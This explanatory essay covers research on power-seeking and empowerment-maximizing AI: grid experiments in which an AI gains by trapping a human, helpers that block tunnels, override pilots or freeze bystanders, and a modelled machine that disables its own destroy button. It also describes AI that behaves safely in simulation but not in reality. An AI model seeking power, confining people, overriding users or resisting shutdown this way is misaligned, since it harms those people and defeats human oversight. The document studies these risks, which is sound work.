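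Suppose two beginners play chess so badly that either would win by making the best possible moves while the other kept making mistakes. Each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, even though their rewards add up to 0. If both learn to play perfectly, the total falls to 0, and neither can then gain POWER unless the other loses it. Stavrianos suggests that power becomes scarcer in this way as agents get smarter.

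The theorem assumes that the players are complete opponents, which people and a superintelligence probably wouldn't be. At the other extreme, Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, Tarsney expects one agent's power to come at least partly at the expense of others', but leaves open how much.

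### Goals that have nothing to do with each other

Harris and Suo's experiments cover the cases in between. The simplest uses a three-by-three grid. At each step, the human and the AI each stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, and they can share a cell. A state is the pair of their positions, so there are 81 states. A goal gives each state a random reward between 0 and 1.

The human learns first. While the AI moves at random, the human finds the best policy for each goal, treating the AI as part of the environment. The researchers then freeze these policies, and the AI learns the best response to each one for each of its own goals. They chose this order because a powerful AI would learn so quickly that human behavior would seem fixed by comparison.

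Next, the researchers calculate how well each agent does from each state, averaged over many pairs of goals. The human still follows the old policies, which no longer suit a world with a trained AI in it. The human's POWER therefore measures how well someone who can't adapt would do in a world that the AI dominates.

Finally, the researchers correlate the two agents' POWER across all 81 states. A correlation of 1 means that states that are better for one agent are always better for the other, and a negative correlation means that they tend to be worse for the other.

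When the two agents always had the same goal, the correlation was 1. The human did slightly better in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the AI shared the human's goal and could make better use of the central position.

When the goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5. The human did best in the centre with the AI in a corner, and did worse the more options the AI had. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", in which the agents compete for useful positions although neither opposes the other's final goal.

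The researchers also mixed the two cases, so that the agents had the same goal with some probability and unrelated goals otherwise. The correlation stayed negative until the agents shared a goal about 20% of the time. This figure depends on how the goals were mixed, and real goals might overlap in other ways. For example, two agents could agree about most outcomes even though the AI's favourite outcome was the human's worst.

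The agents can walk through each other, but they still compete because each agent's reward depends on both positions. When the AI moves, the human's reward can change even if the human stays in the same cell. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, their POWER would have been uncorrelated. The experiment therefore assumes, as the critics do, that people and the AI care about the same states, and it shows that they can compete even when their preferences over those states are unrelated.

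The result is also weaker evidence about the AI's motives than the correlation suggests. The AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, apparently because it could exploit the human's frozen policy from almost anywhere, so it had little to gain by driving the human out of the centre. As with the weaker pendulum, the human lost control mainly as a side effect.

### Longer horizons, larger grids and blocked corridors

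In experiments with a single agent, Harris found that the best positions depend on how far ahead the agent looks. In a maze, a short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at every junction, because it cared only about the next few moves. A far-sighted agent had the most POWER near the centre, where no cell was far away. The same pattern appeared on an irregular grid of 220 cells. Harris took this as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete more, since they would all want the same few places.

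Harris and Suo then put both agents, with unrelated goals, into a maze of 31 cells. They compared a discount rate of 0.1, at which a reward two steps away is worth only 1% of an immediate one, with a rate of 0.99, at which a reward keeps half its value for about 69 steps. They also ran each version with a rule that the agents couldn't occupy the same cell, so that one could block the other's way. The correlations between the agents' POWER were:

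| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Contrary to Harris's hint, the agents competed less when they looked further ahead, as long as they could pass through each other. When they couldn't, short-sighted agents both lost options by standing side by side, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. But when the agents were far-sighted, blocking gave the AI a new way to gain at the human's expense. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps away from being able to shut the human in.

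This advantage appeared quite suddenly as the researchers raised the discount rate above about 0.9, at which a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of an immediate one. If real AI systems behaved similarly, tests on short-sighted systems might give no warning of what more far-sighted ones would do.

A correlation measures how consistently the agents' interests conflict, but not how large the resulting losses are. In one comparison, moving the AI from a corridor to a junction lowered the short-sighted human's POWER only from 0.680 to 0.653. A superintelligence might cause far larger losses, but the experiment can't show how large, because neither agent can build, destroy or permanently change anything in the maze.

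Harris and Suo describe their results as examples of what can happen, not as a systematic study. The random rewards are also unrealistic, since in real life a few outcomes often matter far more than the rest. In early tests, the results depended fairly strongly on how the untrained AI behaved while the human was learning. Harris has since announced the release of the software, POWERplay, so that others can vary such assumptions.

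The researchers also concede that the setting models only the limit case, in which the AI has far outpaced people. During the transition to that point, people could change their behaviour as they saw what the AI was doing, and the AI would have to guess how they would respond. That might help people, but it might also create new conflicts. For example, two builders who want exactly the same house may each stockpile bricks if neither is sure what the other will do. The AI in these experiments never faces that uncertainty, because it knows the human's policy perfectly.

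### If POWER were the goal

Each simulated agent pursued an ordinary goal rather than trying to maximize POWER, and the researchers calculated how useful each position was for such goals. An AI with one of these goals might cross the centre of the maze on its way somewhere else, and the human could then return to the centre. An agent that sought POWER for its own sake would have no reason to leave the centre once it got there.

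Turner and colleagues describe a case where the two kinds of agent behave differently even earlier. It resembles a choice between going to a railway hub with trains to three cities and taking a bus to a smaller station with trains to two of them. The hub offers more POWER (3/4 compared with 2/3), but two-thirds of travellers with random goals should take the bus, because the hub is a detour for them. An agent that maximizes POWER would always go to the hub. Competition over the most powerful positions should therefore be fiercer among option-maximizing agents than among agents with ordinary goals.

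People could build such an agent by accident. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that the rewards people give an AI often mix what they ultimately want with what they see as a useful step toward it. In their example, an agent that gets even a small reward for completing the useful step can stay at that step indefinitely instead of going on to the real goal. If people rewarded an AI for gaining money, access and influence because these are useful, it might come to seek them without limit.

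The dead-end corridor suggests how an option-maximizing agent might treat people. To keep the human shut in, the AI had to stay at the mouth of the corridor, so it could not move elsewhere. Harris reports that the AI did better by keeping its own options open, but that being able to trap the human was still valuable to it. An agent that wanted POWER might therefore let people move about while making sure it could confine them at any time, much as the machine with two switches left switch Y alone because it could always seize that switch later.

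Averaging over a different set of goals could change this. When the AI always shared the human's goal, its POWER equaled the human's in every state, so it had more POWER when the human had more options. An AI that maximized its POWER over goals it expected to share with people would therefore have a reason to protect their freedom, but its designers would have to specify those goals. An AI that averaged over unrelated goals would be largely indifferent to where people were until it could block them.

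### Options that cannot be ranked

Tarsney's doubts about predicting behaviour from power-seeking rest on a proof that no complete ranking of situations by power can always match what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose. The proof compares two kinds of influence over a lottery. With ten possible outcomes, it works as follows:

- With a veto, the agent rules out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely.
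- With a boost, the agent picks one outcome, which gets a 25% chance, while each of the other nine gets about 8%.

An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one should choose the veto, which guarantees it a happy outcome, while the boost gives it a 92% chance. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome should choose the boost, which gives it a 25% chance, compared with 11% for the veto. Nobody can say which choice is more likely without knowing which kind of agent it is, so neither form of influence counts as more power.

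An option-maximizing agent doesn't have this problem, because its measure of options ranks the choices, but the ranking depends on which measure it uses. The veto gives about 0.15 bits of empowerment and the boost about 0.13, so an agent that maximizes empowerment would choose the veto. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the boost gives more POWER (0.57 compared with 0.55), so an agent that maximizes POWER would choose the boost. Someone who knew only that a superintelligence "wanted to keep its options open" couldn't predict which it would choose.

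Tarsney makes an exception for agents that might gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because it would make almost any goal easier to achieve. Most agents will be tempted to seek such power unless they already expect to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks the theory may predict relatively little in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to control everything. The theory's predictions are therefore strongest for a single superintelligence that could overpower everyone.

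### Does counting goals show a drive to disempower people?

Turner and colleagues support their claims about power-seeking by comparing each goal with all the others that result from reshuffling its rewards among the states. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one final state, the "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. Whatever the original goal, most reshufflings put the highest reward somewhere other than that screen. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, at least for an agent that maximizes its average long-run reward.

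Thorstad objects that this says little about any actual agent. Reshuffling the values of someone who would help an old woman across the street could produce values that favour robbing her. Most reshufflings would favour a crime, because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. But that doesn't make the person likely to commit one, because their upbringing didn't pick their values at random, and neither does an AI's training. Turner now has a related doubt about this line of work. A note now above Stavrianos's post says it is a mistake to treat rewards as an AI's goals, because rewards shape an AI during training but don't necessarily become its goals.

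These are good reasons not to infer from the theorems that AI systems will seek power, but that dispute doesn't cover an agent whose final goal is to have options.

Thorstad's other objections do bear on such an agent. One is that the theorems cover avoiding shutdown, but an AI might resist being switched off without wanting to control humanity. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This is close to the argument that people are worth keeping as a source of novelty, and it has the same weakness, because the machine would have to value those interactions more than whatever it could do with control. An agent that always wants more options also has no natural stopping point short of full control.

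The last objection is a thought experiment. Suppose an AI can enter "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which it might, for instance, count sheep. Once inside, it can move freely between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going in. Thorstad argues that if AIs would really go in, people have an easy way to make them harmless. But if AIs would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what they will do, and the argument that they will avoid shutdown fails too. Thorstad's paper appeared in June 2026, and nobody seems to have published a direct reply.

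Dreamland probably wouldn't trap an agent that only counts states. From the entrance, an agent that looks even two steps ahead can already count every state inside, along with the states it could still reach outside, so going in would only reduce the number it could reach. As with the flooded valley, the agent would do better to wait, and it would have a reason to stop anyone who might close the entrance.

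## A machine that maximizes one person's options

An agent that maximizes only its own options often has a reason to take control away from people. As a remedy, Jacob Cannell recommends in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that it maximize people's options instead. He considers an AI that maximizes only its own empowerment the purest form of dangerous AI, because it "does not love or hate us, but simply does not care", and one that maximizes only other people's empowerment the purest form of friendly AI.

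The two designs would work in almost the same way. Each uses a learned model of the world to predict how events could unfold under different plans. It finds a particular agent in each predicted future, estimates how much that agent could do from there, and chooses the plan with the highest estimate. That agent is the AI itself in the selfish design and the people it serves in the altruistic one. Cannell concludes that the designs share most of their technical obstacles, so progress toward the dangerous machine is also progress toward the friendly one.

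In the two-switch model, having the machine maximize the person's options is enough to protect the person. The machine has no reason to seize switch Y. It does best by setting switch X wherever the person asks, which raises the person's options from 3 bits to 5.

Cannell prefers this goal to a detailed model of human values because values change and an AI that locked in a mistaken version of them could do lasting harm. If power is a convergent instrumental goal, the AI could help people by increasing their power without knowing what they wanted it for.

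### Telling the two machines apart

Cannell accepts that an altruistic AI would also seek power for itself at first, since knowledge and resources would let it do more for people later. Its plans would be much like a selfish AI's until some later point, which depends on how far ahead each AI plans. He calls this probably bad news, because people might not be able to tell the two apart by what they say or do. For example, either one could buy data centres and make friends in government.

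Cannell suggests examining the AI's internal workings, or testing it in a simulated world where the difference might show up sooner. Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, also favours such tests, but warns that the same training could produce a safe AI in the simulation and an unsafe one in reality, because the two worlds differ. People might therefore discover which machine they had built only after it had become powerful. Even the altruistic machine would hold great power for a while, and people would depend on it to hand that power over.

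### The door and the blocked tunnel

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tested a helper of this kind on a small grid. Another program, the leader, stood in for the person and had already learned to walk to an apple. Without being given the leader's goal, the helper tried to maximize the variety of states the leader could reach some number of steps later, excluding variety caused by the helper's own moves.

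In one test, a door between the leader and the apple stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that counted options far enough ahead, and gave enough weight to later ones, went to the switch and stayed there. More short-sighted helpers did nothing useful, and the leader never got the apple.

In another test, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end tunnel, and the leader could reach it without help. Some helpers blocked the entrance because they looked only a short way ahead when they counted the leader's options, and a tunnel offers very few. On an open grid, someone can reach 25 cells within three steps, but from the end of a long tunnel they can reach only 4. These helpers kept the leader out to protect options that the leader didn't want, whereas the AI in Harris and Suo's maze gained by shutting the human into a dead end.

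Helpers with a longer horizon stepped aside, probably because the leader can walk back out of the tunnel. Over 12 steps, the longest horizon in the experiment, the leader loses few options by going in. But if that is why the longer horizon helped, it wouldn't help with choices that people can't reverse. A far-sighted helper would have an even stronger reason to block a tunnel with no way back.

The helpers also did well in two larger games, where the researchers simplified the measure to the variety of the leader's next move. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it. The leader did about as well with an option-maximizing helper as with one rewarded for the leader's success. In a game of tag, three option-maximizing helpers protected the leader better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because the leader's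 options gave the helpers feedback at every step, whereas the shared reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader.

### Guessing what someone wants

An earlier experiment compared this approach with guessing the person's goal. In a simulation by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), four heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid. A helper could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. The researchers ran 100 trials with each kind of helper:

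| What the helper did | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between two possible goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Chose between two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treated every cell as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increased the person's options | 100% | 4.8 |

A helper that guessed wrong sometimes pushed a block onto the person's goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the helper no new information, so neither made further progress. The helper that increased options avoided this problem, but took almost twice as long as one that chose between two goals, one of them correct. A superintelligence would probably be much better at guessing people's goals, so the advantage of increasing options might shrink.

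### Twenty people land a spacecraft

Du and colleagues then tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which players use thrusters to steer a spacecraft to a landing site. Each person played 50 rounds with each of two AI copilots, which could override the player's commands and kept learning during play. Neither copilot had access to the landing site's location. Both received rewards for successful landings, but one also received a small bonus for keeping the craft controllable. The program estimated controllability by simulating 10 random continuations of the flight and measuring how widely the craft's final positions varied.

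Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot that earned the bonus and 17% of the time with the other. On a seven-point scale, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 compared with 5.55). They reported more control over the craft (4.7 compared with 3.6), but that difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

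The result supports adding a small empowerment bonus to another goal, not making empowerment the only goal. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because a hovering craft can move in more directions than a landed one. It treated the landing site much as Franzmeyer's short-sighted helpers treated the tunnel.

Cannell replies that the game is too short to be a fair test. Landing would preserve the most options if fuel were limited and the pilot could live for years afterward. That is true, but the copilot would still be choosing the plan with the most options, so it might refuse to land for someone who wanted to settle in a remote place and never fly again.

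### Larger games and language models

Measuring someone's options becomes very hard in a complicated world. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made it easier by using effective empowerment, which a program can learn to estimate by watching how people behave. Their helper outperformed earlier methods in simulated tests, including harder versions of the blocks task, and the method scaled to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

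Myers and colleagues also proved that, with a long enough horizon, a person's effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward they can expect. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that the person can eventually reach every state. Irreversible choices violate the second assumption, so the proof gives little reassurance about the cases where an option-maximizing helper is most likely to interfere with the person.

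In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. They reasoned that if a programmer's next words are easy to predict, writing them adds little information to the program. They therefore trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer would have a real choice. To find the stopping points, they used a copy of the model without this training to estimate how likely each continuation was. Each training example ended before the probability of the whole continuation fell below a threshold, about 80% in the simulated tests and 6% in the test with people.

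In that test, 18 people compared the assistant with an ordinary one whose suggestions the researchers had capped at 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Most (78%) said they would enjoy using the new assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant also interrupted less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. In simulations where another language model played the programmer, the training raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a baseline assistant.

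These results show that an assistant can be more useful when it leaves decisions to people. But the method never measures what the programmer could do, and it treats predictable choices as unimportant. A superintelligence might be able to predict nearly everything a person would write or do. If it followed the same rule, it would do nearly everything for them and leave them hardly any decisions.

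Ellis and colleagues also warn that someone could train an assistant to empower itself, which would create a general power-seeking agent. The similarity that Cannell finds encouraging is therefore also dangerous, because a small change to a helpful machine's goal could make it seek power for itself.

### Power that people never use

Byrnes objects that people want power mainly to get other things, such as friendship, beauty and fun. A machine that maximizes people's future power would help them gain it but resist when they tried to use it up. It would have a reason to make people save money forever. It might also replace trust between friends with contracts that coordinate people better, and then remove the feelings that people no longer needed.

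Charlie Steiner makes a similar objection in a comment under Cannell's post. He argues that people's values normally change in different directions, but a machine that maximized their power would steer ordinary people and sadists alike toward wanting only power.

A simple example shows why the machine would try to change people's wishes instead of just restraining them. Suppose someone has a voucher for any one of seven trips. Each day they can take one of the trips or keep the voucher, so they have eight possible futures, or 3 bits. Once they use the voucher, they have zero bits. A machine that adds up their bits over many days would therefore get the highest total if they never used it. But if it locked the voucher in a safe, they could no longer choose a trip, and their score would fall to zero immediately. The machine would do best by leaving them free to use the voucher while making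 sure they didn't want to.

Effective empowerment would avoid this result, because someone who reliably keeps the voucher conveys no information by keeping it. But it would reward the machine for making the person's choices varied, whether or not the trips were good.

Cannell agrees that a machine that maximized only a person's empowerment would always put long-term power ahead of short-term enjoyment. Commenters give other examples of people who knowingly give up options, such as tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. The machine would also oppose anyone's decision to die. Cannell defends this because he thinks nearly everyone who is suicidal would choose to live without their suffering if they could. Another commenter considers euthanasia the moral choice in some situations and points out that several countries allow it.

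### Would Cannell's changes solve the problem?

Cannell's main answer is to have the AI learn what people want in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term, where he thinks their wishes are much harder to predict. The AI would then let someone buy an expensive meal and eat it alone at home, his example of a pleasure that brings no power. But many things people care about last for decades. Parents might want to raise their children in a religion that forbids most careers, and the AI would still favour whatever gave the family more power. Byrnes suspects that if the AI could learn to respect such wishes too, the empowerment part of its goal might be unnecessary or even harmful.

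*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, warns that optimizing assistants for short-term user satisfaction may undermine users' long-term empowerment. A machine that pursued both goals would need a rule for choosing between them when they conflicted, and that rule would determine the outcome of nearly every disputed case.

Cannell also suggests adjusting the AI's discount rate to match people's own impatience, so that it would trade some later options for more options now. This works if what people buy gives them options, as a holiday in an unfamiliar city might, but not if they just want to enjoy something. Suppose the machine gives each day's options half as much weight as the previous day's. Keeping the voucher forever is then worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 bits, while using it today is worth only the 3 bits the person had before choosing. If each day counts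 for a tenth as much as the one before, the totals are 3.33 and 3. The machine prefers keeping the voucher unless it gives later days no weight at all, in which case it has no reason to keep the person alive until tomorrow. Cannell warns that too much discounting breaks the link between power and people's long-term values.

His most effective change is to have the AI maximize people's power as of a set date, such as 2048. Its goal wouldn't depend on how they spent that power in 2049, and Byrnes agrees that this avoids the problem of endless hoarding. But until 2048 the AI would still have a reason to make people save their power, and perhaps to make them thriftier by nature. After 2048 it would have no reason to protect them, so they would need to be firmly in control by then.

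Cannell doubts that the AI would reshape people, since a superhuman AI could make them rich more easily by doing the work itself. That is a good reason not to turn people into better earners, but the AI would still have reason to make them spend less. He adds that the AI must preserve people's identities, or it would be empowering someone else. Steiner answers that the AI would treat this as a limit and change everything the limit allowed. Cannell grants that the AI would eventually have reason to alter some aspects of people's minds, once their minds were what held them back, though he expects most of these changes to be in people's long-term interest.

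### Options that people can use

The machine might also give people options that are worthless to them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with a helper that chooses which of two things a person can control for three steps. One is a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one switch or wait, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits. The other is a set of four goals that the person might have. The person can reach one goal at the first, second or third step, or none, which makes 13 possibilities, or 3.7 bits. A helper that maximizes empowerment chooses the board, so the person reaches none of the goals.

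One of Cannell's commenters imagines a more extreme case, where the machine puts a person in front of a box that scrambles each of their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but would not know what they were choosing.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid such outcomes with the goal-based measure of power mentioned earlier, which also accounts for people's mistakes. They haven't yet tested the idea in experiments, but they work out how such a machine would probably behave. It would limit the number of choices it offered, since people choose badly when they have very many options. It would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order. In one example, where the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, it asks for confirmation once and then obeys.

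The machine obeys because a person has no power to attain a goal if the machine always blocks the last step. This partly answers Byrnes's objection about spending, but the machine would still have a reason to delay carrying out irreversible orders, since waiting lets the person keep the choice for longer.

The same reasoning affects whether people could switch the machine off. Heitzig and Potham find that it would usually let people use a pause button, unless they depended on the machine too heavily or were too likely to press the button. But in most of the cases they consider, it would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would lose its help for good. People could then have great power over almost everything else but be unable to get rid of the machine.

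### What the person keeps

A machine that maximizes one person's options would, in most respects, preserve that person rather than disempower them. The person would have no options if dead and few if imprisoned, so the machine would have a reason to keep them alive, healthy and free to move about. They would be far better off than if they lived alongside a machine that maximizes only its own options.

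A machine that maximizes a person's options would have reason to prevent choices that leave that person with fewer options afterwards. Someone might want to give away a fortune, join a silent monastery or spend their whole life in the village where they were born. A human adviser who disapproved could only argue with them, but a superintelligence might be persuasive enough to stop anyone from wanting such a life. It would not count this as a loss, because nobody would have fewer options.

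## The bystander who is left out of the count

A machine that maximizes one person's options has no reason to protect anyone else's. A bystander is someone the machine affects but whose options are not in its objective. In the flock that served a single leader, all the other agents gave up their own freedom to turn. If a superintelligence maximized only the options of one owner, company or government, nearly everyone on Earth would be a bystander.

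Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, simulated an assistant, the user it serves and a bystander. They later retitled the paper *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

### Measuring the bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues estimate effective empowerment by simulating many random three-step continuations and measuring how much an agent's first move reveals about where it ends up. They add up these estimates for the bystander over a run, giving later steps less weight. If the total is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

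The comparison is therefore with a world that has a random assistant, not one that has no assistant. A random assistant also gets in people's way, so a bystander could be worse off than if they had been left alone and still not count as disempowered.

The paper proves a theorem about when such losses occur. Some of the assistant's possible actions help the user at the bystander's expense. Let η be how many more of these the trained assistant chooses than the random one would, δ the least that each costs the bystander, and ε the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the trained assistant does differently. The bystander's loss is then at least

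ηδ − ε

Suppose the assistant makes ten extra choices of this kind, each leaving the bystander at least 0.3 bits worse off, and its other behaviour gives back at most 2 bits. The bystander then ends up at least 1 bit worse off overall. This is little more than arithmetic, and it can't be used to predict how often an assistant will make such choices. But it does imply that the bystander is harmed only if the assistant takes the chances it has to do harm, and whether it does depends on its objective.

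### Four hundred small worlds

Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts with walls and movable boxes on a five-by-five grid to find out how often assistants take these chances. The user started where boxes could hem it in, so it could benefit from help. The user and the bystander each took the shortest route to their own goal, and neither one's success made the other worse off.

The layouts were divided equally among four kinds of assistant. The weakest could only push boxes next to it, and the second could also pull them. The third had no body and could move any box at any time. The fourth could do the same and also freeze the bystander for three steps. The researchers trained each kind with two objectives: to maximize the user's empowerment, or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.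 (The paper's own caption has "the user" here, but its text makes clear that the bystander is meant.)

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective mattered more for assistants that could do more. The difference between the objectives was too large to put down to chance for the two stronger assistants, but it could easily be chance for the two weaker ones.

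The paper's definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small. If the tally follows that definition, an assistant that ignored the bystander and slightly helped or hindered it by chance would have a rate of around 50%. Only the 96% rate is far above that. The 27% and 31% rates would mean that the bystander usually did no worse than with a random assistant.

### Four ways to lose control

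Yang and colleagues also looked at how the harm came about, choosing layouts where the bystander lost the most:

- An assistant that could only push moved boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run while the bystander kept trying to reach it.
- An assistant that could push and pull built a bottleneck out of boxes and stood in it until the user came that way. This happened in some training runs and not in others.
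- An assistant that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user's goal never appeared there.
- An assistant with the power to freeze used it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

None of these assistants stood to gain from the bystander's loss itself. The third did nothing to the bystander, which can be as bad as interference for someone who needs help. It did more harm when it inferred the user's goal, because it then had no reason to take the corner into account. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment at least counted the corner as somewhere the user might go.

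The first case had the opposite result and occurred only under empowerment maximization. An assistant that knows where its user is heading has less reason to stay on someone else's goal.

More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Among those that maximized empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% once the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant then had so many ways to help the user that it seldom needed one that hurt the bystander. This is mildly encouraging, since a superintelligence would have even more ways to help. But a grid of 25 cells limits how much empowerment the user can gain, and a superintelligence working for someone who could always use more land or energy might always have a reason to take more.

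The power to freeze the bystander had the most striking effect. An assistant that inferred the user's goal apparently treated the bystander's movements as noise and stopped them. An assistant that maximized empowerment estimated the user's options by simulating futures in which the bystander wandered at random. The researchers argue that this assistant had less reason to stop the bystander's movements because it had already allowed for them.

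That explanation is a hypothesis, and it seems to conflict with the two-switch model, where an unpredictable person lowered the machine's score and gave it a reason to lock them out. The two cases probably differ in the size of the disturbance, because the simulated user's own later moves were also random, which adds far more noise to the result than a bystander who can block one cell. The comparison may also make the assistant look better than it is, since a random assistant with this power presumably freezes the bystander now and then. In any case, this protection came from a shortcut in the calculation that a superintelligence wouldn't need if it predicted people accurately.

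The bystander in these experiments never reacts to what the assistant does. A real bystander might complain, sue or resist, which could restrain a weak assistant but provoke a strong one.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. The idea goes back to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020), in which van der Heiden, Salge and colleagues added a measure of shared empowerment to the ordinary rewards of agents that had to work together. They warned that empowerment rewards agents for reacting to one another even when the reaction is bad, and they relied on the ordinary reward to favor good reactions.

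Yang and colleagues tested the joint objective on a separate set of 110 layouts, where each human had to pick up a key before going to its goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached its goal more often, but the user did so less often.

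So the remedy works about half the time and leaves the user worse off. The researchers suggest that an assistant that makes this trade-off might be better aligned with the values of society as a whole, but a customer would still have a reason to buy one that serves only its user. The joint objective also requires information about what each bystander is able to do, which is manageable for one simulated figure on a grid but much harder to get for a whole city.

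Another remedy is to give every bystander their own assistant. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something like this with language models that were pursuing ordinary tasks rather than options. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message one another, teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% when a single Opus 5 agent acted for everyone. Opus 5 agents never cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, while agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, did so about four to seven times per run.

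Separate agents can do well with good rules. In a simulated clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent without those instructions. But the agents on each team were equally capable. A bystander whose assistant was far weaker than a superintelligence would be in much the same position as the weaker pendulum.

### Sum, average or worst-off

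A single machine that serves everyone could combine their options in several ways. Suppose four villagers have 4 bits each, and the machine can leave them alone or carry out one of two plans. The first plan takes everything from one villager and gives the other three 8 bits each. The second divides the village's resources among the villagers and 20 new digital minds, so that all 24 have 2 bits each.

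| Plan | Sum | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the villagers alone | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Take everything from one villager | 24 bits | 6 bits | 0 bits |
| Create 20 new minds | 48 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

A machine that maximizes the sum of bits creates the new minds, one that maximizes the average ruins one villager, and one that protects the worst-off leaves everybody alone. The result for the sum changes if the machine adds up futures instead of bits. Ruining the villager then scores 769, while the other two options score 64 and 96, so the machine would ruin the villager.

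Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a rule between the sum and the worst-off. Let X be roughly the number of goals a person can reliably attain. The machine tries to keep this total, taken over all people, as small as possible:

Σ 1 / X^ξ

The exponent ξ sets how strongly the rule favours people with little power. With ξ = 1, the value used in the 2025 paper, a person with 16 attainable goals adds 1/16 to the total and a person with one adds 1. If each villager's futures are also their attainable goals, the three plans score 0.25, 1.01 and 6, and the machine leaves the villagers alone.

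The rule is meant to protect a person's last choice. Taking one of someone's last two options raises the total by 1/2. Another person with two options contributes only 1/2 to the total, so giving more power to that person alone can't make up for the loss. People with many options get less protection. Taking one of someone's 100 options is acceptable if another person with 100 gets two more, or if a person with 200 gets five more.

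Gains to enough other people can still outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. If two other people have two options each, raising both above four makes up for reducing a third person from two to one. Heitzig and Potham later proved that gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with two options each cannot outweigh this loss. Protecting the last choice against gains to everyone now alive would take a ξ of about 33, and the machine would then give almost no weight to anyone except the person with the fewest options.

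The flooded valley shows how much the machine's choice depends on ξ. Suppose 500 people live there with 16 attainable goals each, and flooding it leaves them with one each. The electricity doubles the attainable goals of each of a million people in a city from 1,024 to 2,048. If the machine adds up bits, the city gains a million and the valley loses 2,000, so it floods the valley. With ξ = 1, the valley's losses add 469 to the total and the city's gains subtract 488, so the machine still floods it, but by a narrow margin. With ξ = 2, the losses add 498 and the gains subtract only 0.7, so the machine doesn't flood it.

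The rule also does not always divide resources among people. If each person's power in bits is the square of the resources they get, splitting one unit equally between two people gives each a quarter of a bit, while giving it all to one gives that person a whole bit. Heitzig and Potham calculate that with ξ = 1 the machine would then give everything to one person. They expect an equal split in more ordinary cases, such as when power grows in proportion to resources.

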